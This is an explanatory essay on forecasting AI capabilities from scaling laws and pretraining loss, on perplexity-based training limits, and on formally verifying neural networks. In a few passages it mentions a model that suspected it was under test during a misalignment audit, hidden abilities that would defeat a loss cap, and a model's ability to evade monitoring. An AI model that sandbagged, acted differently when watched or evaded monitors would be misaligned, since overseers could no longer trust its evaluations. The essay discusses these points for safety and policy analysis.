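E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and so estimates the entropy of the text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 (for size) + 0.251 (for data) = 1.993. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute but had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. The formula therefore predicted a lower loss for Chinchilla, which was indeed better at most tasks. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice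 exam questions, but nobody could have calculated that margin from the formula.

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to forecast its final loss on a body of internal code, and the forecast was very close.

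A curve like this holds only for one training recipe, because better data and algorithms lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. Several American laws use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, added that algorithms had improved so quickly that total training compute had become a far worse guide to ability than loss.

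### From loss to tasks

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It fitted a power law relating the average logarithm of the pass rate to training compute, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Other tasks didn't follow such a curve. In one called hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome, and must say whether taking the bet was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, not the outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, even though larger models before it had done worse than smaller ones and anyone extending that trend would have expected it to fail.

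*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many abilities it calls emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights and about 10^23 operations, roughly five times as much compute, for the same skill.

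Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts (0.8^10), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 60%. Steady improvement at each step therefore appears as a sudden rise on a graph of completed tasks.

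"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" presents evidence that apparently sudden gains in ability can come from how a test is scored. When GPT-3's arithmetic was scored by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the right option first.

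This explanation of the graphs is convincing, but it is of limited help in forecasting. If a developer forecasts 90% success per step and the true figure is between 85% and 95%, the success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The developer must also know what the steps are and have a way to score them. And for some tasks, only complete success matters. A program that breaks into a computer usually has to get every step right, so an attacker's success rate would still jump even if a researcher's finer measure showed smooth improvement.

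Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides its probability among particular wrong answers, which scale affects much less regularly than it affects the loss on the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve tests. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, the model answers correctly. If they get 40%, 20% and 10%, it answers incorrectly, even though the loss on the right answer is the same.

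Simple forecasts of task scores from loss work in a minority of cases. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that a straightforward scaling law fitted 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped, went up and down, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

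### The best results for forecasting

Forecasts do better when they predict the best score that developers can reach with a given budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) used thousands of test results from post-trained models. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to a high quantile of the scores, which only a small share of models exceed. They fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones.

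Most of the curves held for newer models. This is the best evidence that compute limits what developers can achieve in practice, and it covers post-training, which a forecast of loss leaves out. But the curve for mathematical reasoning kept rising, apparently because of new training methods, so a bound from older models would have been too low for newer ones with the same compute. Each curve describes what developers have achieved on a benchmark so far. A new training method can move it, and by design some models lie above it.

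Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published forecasts that can now be checked in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The researchers extrapolated how users' ratings of the best chatbots rise with release date, and then how scores on difficult tests rise with those ratings. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model must fix real problems in existing software, they predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks and general-purpose agents with little special preparation would solve 54%.

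In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the leading score at the time. The same model solved about 74% in a minimal scaffold that gave it little more than a command line. The first forecast was about six points too high, and the second was about 20 points too low if the minimal scaffold is a fair match for what the researchers meant by little preparation. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

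These forecasts, made about a year ahead, were useful for anyone planning for AI programmers. But the low-effort forecast was off by 20 points. That is a serious problem for anyone who wanted to rule out a capability, because a cautious reader might have taken that forecast as what a model could do without expert help.

### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The proposal made the question of what loss can predict a practical one for those developers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the log-perplexity that OpenAI reported is the loss itself.

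*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It was below 0.8 for the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and an unreleased model (0.732). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, associates losses below 0.8 with the first transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, although the differences in loss look small. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (e^−0.99), compared with about 47% for a loss of 0.761.

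The proposal was for developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as adding, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki, who perhaps has the best access to such data, thus expects the loss to indicate that important capabilities are coming, but not which ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a blunter comment from Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

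Even the date when models will enter this range is uncertain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. It would take about two and a half months to fall from 0.732 to 0.70 at the new rate, but almost a year and a half at the old one.

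The faster rate has a plausible ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, it may not last. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change, after GPT-4, in how it splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

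Differences in how models split text into tokens cause a bigger problem for comparisons between companies. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole passage, with a total penalty of 300. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters would solve this if everyone used the same test text.

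### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own training losses. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

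The following figures, from 机器之心's account of the post, show how much this matters. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine results on many benchmarks into one number. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
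|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also put o3 ahead of GPT-4.5, at 147 to 137, with error ranges that don't overlap. Anthropic's own models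 show a smaller reversal, as Opus 5.5 had a higher loss than the internal model from August but outscored it.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it needs to be without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training partly for a different objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would lose little by doing this. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As preliminary evidence, Kaplan reports that among four recent Claude models post-trained together, the ones with stronger pretraining scored better in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. But the best model was also the most likely to suspect it was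 being tested, which makes its score hard to interpret.

Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and would also measure the model after post-training, including its general capability and its ability to evade monitoring. Developers must run the model to measure these. Measuring loss also requires forward passes, but a developer can forecast it without them.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would improve if their loss stopped falling. The estimate used 19 open-weight reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on text more recent than its training data, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the capability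 score from the log-perplexity and the release date.

At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) would remain even if perplexity did not improve. On this estimate, two models with equal perplexity released two years apart would differ by about 14 points. The estimate barely changed whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's use of code had distorted its trend.

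The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, so perplexity and date together are a good guide to a model's general ability. Ivanov is cautious about applying the result to closed frontier models, especially if a cap on perplexity made developers put all their effort into post-training. In that case, the historical rate could be too low.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still support a simple limit, under which developers would train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think other ways of slowing AI would be better, because post-training alone might already be able to turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. Developers might also stockpile improvements during the limit and apply them all at once when it ended.

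Both they and Ivanov describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens in any ordinary text, so its perplexity is infinite (because −log 0 is infinite), but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice such a crude trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company has other reasons to change its training objective.

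The example matters beyond cheating because it shows that a high loss cannot prove a model lacks an ability. The models in Ivanov's sample followed a regular pattern because their developers were all trying to make them predict and perform well.

### What post-training adds

After a developer measures a base model's loss, post-training changes what the model does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards for correct answers. The model's first-attempt success rate on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, although the base model's loss was the same throughout.

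Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates such abilities or brings out existing ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more. This suggests that the training made models use successful lines of reasoning more often but did not add new ones.

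*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports the opposite for longer training. After more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Such comparisons can hardly settle the matter, because a base model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row and look just like one that could never succeed. Reinforcement learning might also combine several existing skills into a procedure that the base model would almost never produce, and whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

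Whichever view is right, the base model's loss cannot rule out a capability. If post-training creates abilities, they don't exist yet when that loss is measured. If post-training brings out rare successes, the abilities are already there, but a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may have the same loss as one that never solves it. In that case, sampling the base model many times might give some warning, but that requires running it.

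Post-training also affects how regular the trends are. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The change came in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the pseudonymous writer has kept adding to. Progress in Anthropic's models similarly doubled in speed in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. A forecaster who extended either company's earlier trend would have missed the change.

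Progress has also been uneven across skills. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, a developer's choice of training tasks can raise one ability faster than others, and the compute budget doesn't show which.

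### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its skill at hacking. It instead gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

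Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this. It attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which it says also make the model better at repairing flaws. The explanation is plausible because writing an attack takes many of the skills ordinary programming requires. An attack also takes many steps in a row, so moderate gains at each step could produce a large jump in complete attacks, as in the ten-step example.

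Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), was more cautious. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was less clear about how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. A single figure for "hacking" would have hidden the difference between these two closely related skills.

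The model was only seven months ahead of the trend, which alone would have led people to expect attacks of this quality by about November 2026. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the direction and wrong only about the date. But a developer deciding in April whether to release the model needed to know what it could do in April. Relying on the trend would have led the developer to underestimate the model's capability, which is the more dangerous error.

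Loss would not have led to the right answer either. Anthropic's figures put the loss of Mythos Preview at 0.250, compared with 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet 14 months earlier. Someone who saw this fall could reasonably have expected a much stronger model, but could not have told from it that the model would improve more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

### Why an average sets no ceiling on a skill

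Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and a particular skill may affect very little of it. Suppose that one token in a million in a test text depends on noticing a security flaw. If a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 90%, its loss on each falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000045. That is less than 1/200 of one unit in the last digit of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published. Two models could therefore have the same published loss even if one almost always predicted such tokens correctly and the other almost never did.

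A developer could instead measure loss or success on security problems alone and extrapolate from smaller models, as OpenAI did with the HumanEval coding problems. This is probably the most promising approach, but it works best when small models already succeed occasionally. If they all fail every problem, their success rates show no trend to extrapolate. The next larger model might succeed, or models of every size might fail. The developer would also need to know how post-training and tools would change the results.

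A developer can still use forecasts of average performance to estimate roughly how strong its next model will be, which tests have become too easy and when to have safeguards ready. These forecasts also give good reason to expect that a model with a tiny fraction of the usual compute will be weak at most things. But a well-tested low probability for a particular skill would require a long record of forecasts about particular skills, made before training and checked after a serious attempt to bring each skill out. Apollo's forecasts begin such a record, but they cover only a few benchmarks, and no developer seems to have published one for a skill such as exploiting browser flaws.

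## Can the finished weights be checked without running them?

Once training ends, a developer has the finished weights and no longer has to forecast what the network has learned. The weights fix the probability of every reply to every prompt, so they determine whether the model can, for example, exploit a browser flaw. But that answer is hard to extract from them. For some questions about programs, no general method can exist, and for others a method exists but takes far too long.

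### A finite problem

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, is the best-known result of the first kind. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints a working sorting program. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To prove this, suppose we had a checker for the sorting example. Take any program P and write a second program, Q, that runs P, discards its output, and then prints a sorting program. Q reaches the last step only if P stops. Running the checker on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

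In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow relates this theorem to modern neural networks. He writes that people generally know how a well-designed program works, but with a trained network we can mostly only observe its inputs and outputs.

But Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass. A frontier model has a fixed number of layers, accepts prompts up to some maximum length, and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer with unlimited time could check them all. The same is true of whole replies if they have a maximum length. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model gets unlimited time and memory, because it could then run any program, but a stated limit on tokens and tool use keeps the problem finite.

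Trying every prompt could in principle show that a finished model cannot do a task, at least if the task is precisely defined, but it requires running the model on each prompt. A check that avoids running the model must cover enormous numbers of prompts at once.

### How costly an exact answer can be

Most research on exact verification concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The usual question is whether a network φ turns every input in a set P into an output in an acceptable set Q:

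φ(P) ⊆ Q

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that even simple questions of this form are NP-complete. Running the network quickly confirms that a given input violates the property, but finding such an input, or proving that none exists, may take exponentially long in the worst case. A fast method that worked for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

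One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause contains three variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns such formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. Some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 only if the formula has a solution. Anyone who could quickly verify all such networks could therefore quickly solve all such formulas. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

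These results express the asymmetry between presence and absence mathematically. A single input can be a short proof that a network produces some output, but most complexity theorists believe that there is not always a similarly short proof that a network never produces it. If they are right, then for some networks that lack a behaviour, every proof that they lack it is impractically long.

For transformers, the difficulty of checking depends on the limits placed on input length and numerical precision. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a whole input and then accept or reject it, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. No algorithm can decide this for idealised transformers with inputs of any length. The problem becomes decidable if input length is limited, and the version closest to a model with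 a fixed context window is NP-complete. If length is unlimited but each value has a fixed number of bits, the problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so the time needed provably grows faster than any power of the transformer's size.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a still stronger result for a simplified transformer with fixed precision. Deciding whether it accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. This is because a transformer whose size grows only modestly with N can count to 2^(2^N), and the shortest input it accepts may be about that long. For N = 10, this number has 309 digits. No real prompt could be that long, so the result matters less for a frontier model than the NP-completeness of the version with inputs of limited length.

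All these theorems concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that good tools now solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so proving that a problem is NP-complete is no longer a reason to give up on it. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that slight random changes to a hard network's weights would not make it easy to verify. But training does not change weights at random, and it might produce networks that are much easier to verify than the worst case.

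### What the refuted hypotheses change

Until October 2026, many estimates of how hard such problems are relied on the exponential time hypothesis. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for a formula with n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. OpenAI's refutation gives an algorithm whose running time, ignoring smaller factors, is:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

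As n grows, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so no fixed c works. The stronger version of the hypothesis fails too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model found without human input. Both algorithms also count a formula's solutions, and both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

Some lower bounds for verification have lost their support as a result. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers whether a ReLU network with ℓ layers and d inputs ever gives a positive output. A known algorithm needs about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where N is the number of bits in the network's description. The paper had shown that, if the hypothesis held, no algorithm's exponent could grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)². That argument no longer works, but its conclusion might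 still be true, as Computational Complexity notes about such results in general.

The NP-completeness of verification never depended on the hypothesis, and neither did the results for transformers. P versus NP is still open, and Computational Complexity notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use. The new method also does not speed up every NP-complete problem. For example, it does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

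The refutation also has no immediate practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers in practice.

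Someone with a network to verify is therefore no better off than before. But the episode is a good reason not to base the case against verification on unproved assumptions about hardness. Having to exclude every possibility also isn't necessarily hopeless. A reader's comment on Computational Complexity mentions the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved by ruling out every possible denser arrangement.

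### Bounding many inputs at once

One way to verify a ReLU network is to split the problem into cases. Each unit is either active, when it passes its input on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to check. But n units give 2^n cases, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that this quickly becomes a bottleneck. A network with 300 units has about 10^90 cases.

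*Reluplex* avoids splitting most units into their two cases. It first solves the linear equations without requiring each unit to behave like a ReLU, then repairs the units that violate this requirement one at a time. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it splits a unit only after a set number of repairs have failed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how the search ends early if every unit comes to behave like a ReLU, because the values then form a counterexample. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLU units.

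Newer tools mostly calculate bounds on the output. A very small network shows how this works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound it, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each part. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lowest value of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest value of 2 − 0 = 2, so the bound is [−1, 2].

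The bound is sound, since no real output lies outside it, but it is three times as wide as the true range because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. This method would also fail to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though that is true.

We can do better by bounding each unit with straight lines that keep track of x. Between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2 and never below x − 1. Because ReLU(x) is simply x on this range, we get:

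x − x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1)

The left side is at least 0 and the right side is 1, so the bound is exactly [0, 1]. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds like these through an entire network and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

In larger networks, some slack nearly always remains, and depth can multiply it. Suppose that one layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and that the next layer does the same and halves the results, which gives back a and b. If both numbers start in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts them in [−2, 2] after these two layers, although their values have not changed. After 48 such layers, the intervals would be 2^24, or about 17 million, times too wide.

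Linear bounds would remove this error, because a and b cancel exactly, but they can't remove all the slack from a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. In our example, the two lines around ReLU(x − 1) are as much as 1 apart. In a deep network, later layers combine many such gaps. Attention makes this worse by multiplying uncertain quantities and passing the results through exponentials.

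A verifier for image classifiers usually considers tiny changes to one picture, but excluding a capability from a language model would require covering every permitted prompt, with any token in each position. Bounds over such a large set would almost certainly be too loose to exclude any output. A 500-token reply would also require extending the analysis over 500 forward passes, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

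### What verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives a good idea of how far these methods have come. In July 2026, 13 tools tried to prove or refute properties of networks that ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Weights | Input values | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | It keeps the aircraft stable |
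| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Its advice suits the situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

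Verifiers have improved considerably. The 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days each, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all of them, taking less than two minutes per question. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track. Two researchers made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, so AI may well speed up work on verifiers.

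Even so, a language model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 13 million times the size of the vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers kept those transformers narrow and only two or three layers deep because transformers are difficult to verify. The designers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth, have begun work on larger language models, but they describe their 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, as a step towards verifying them.

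Networks much smaller than VGG-16 can also be hard to verify. Six of the competition's image classifiers were trained to be provably resistant to small changes. On one of them, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Difficulty therefore depends on the question and on how the network was trained, as well as on its size.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict when an output is very close to the limit a property sets. A proof about a large model would have to cover the rounded calculations that the hardware performs.

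### Which property would one check?

Even a faster verifier would need a precise definition of the acceptable set Q. For an image classifier, Q is easy to define as the outputs in which the right label has the highest score. Showing that a language model cannot help design a weapon would require a Q containing exactly the texts that would not help anyone design one. Whether a text helps depends on whether its chemistry is correct, what the reader already knows and what equipment the reader has, and no formula over weights and tokens captures all of these factors.

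Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that a rule about inputs and outputs can't express any physical kind of safety, though it can express some useful properties, such as that small changes to a picture don't affect its label. A rule about physical safety has to refer to what happens in the system's surroundings, which requires a mathematical model of them.

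The programme aims to help experts build such models, with AI assistance, for settings such as electricity grids. Teams of people would audit the models, and the AI would have to prove that the probability of harm was below an agreed limit. This might work well for a controller with a defined job, particularly because the programme also plans to train networks that are easy to verify. But a guarantee about that controller in that setting would not show what the frontier model used to build it is unable to do.

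Another approach is to use a second network to define which outputs are acceptable, as the competition does for image generators. A generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, the second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The proof covers only the estimate, so a picture showing the wrong distance would pass if the second network misjudged it as the right one. If a language model judged whether replies were dangerous, a proof would have the same weakness. It would show that the judge would classify no reply as dangerous, but the judge could miss dangerous replies.

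The competition also has a language benchmark, which shows how much a formal property can leave out. Its networks have about 4,000 weights and sort sentences into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The tools then tried to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But the box may leave out rewordings that nobody thought of, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

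Some capabilities are easier to specify. The rules of chess define a legal move, and the inputs that make a given program read past the end of a list can also be defined precisely. A verifier could in principle establish that a model never produces such an input for that program. To show that the model lacks the general skill of finding such inputs, the verifier would need a representative collection of programs and a bound on the model's success rate over every permitted prompt and scaffold.

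Further training makes verification harder, because the property must then hold for every set of weights the training could reach. One tool in the competition, NNV, can analyse small changes to a network's weights. But fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights at once, and someone trying to restore a capability would choose the changes that help most.

### Understanding instead of enumerating

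Someone who understands how a simple sorting program works can be certain that it sorts lists correctly without running it. If researchers understood a network equally well, they might prove things about it without considering its inputs one by one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which procedure a network has learned from its weights and internal activity.

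"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 tiny transformers trained to name the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are about 16.8 million lists, so running a model on every one gives its exact accuracy. These transformers pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it. Because people can understand this method, a shorter proof can use the weights to calculate how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case, and so establish a minimum share of lists that the model must answer correctly.

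The researchers compared 102 strategies for constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was apparent noise in the weights. A proof has to assume that every unexplained error does as much damage as possible, and these worst cases accumulate across the network, much like the slack in interval arithmetic. The proofs also gave lower bounds on accuracy, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. The same kind of reasoning could provide one, but the problem of noise would remain.

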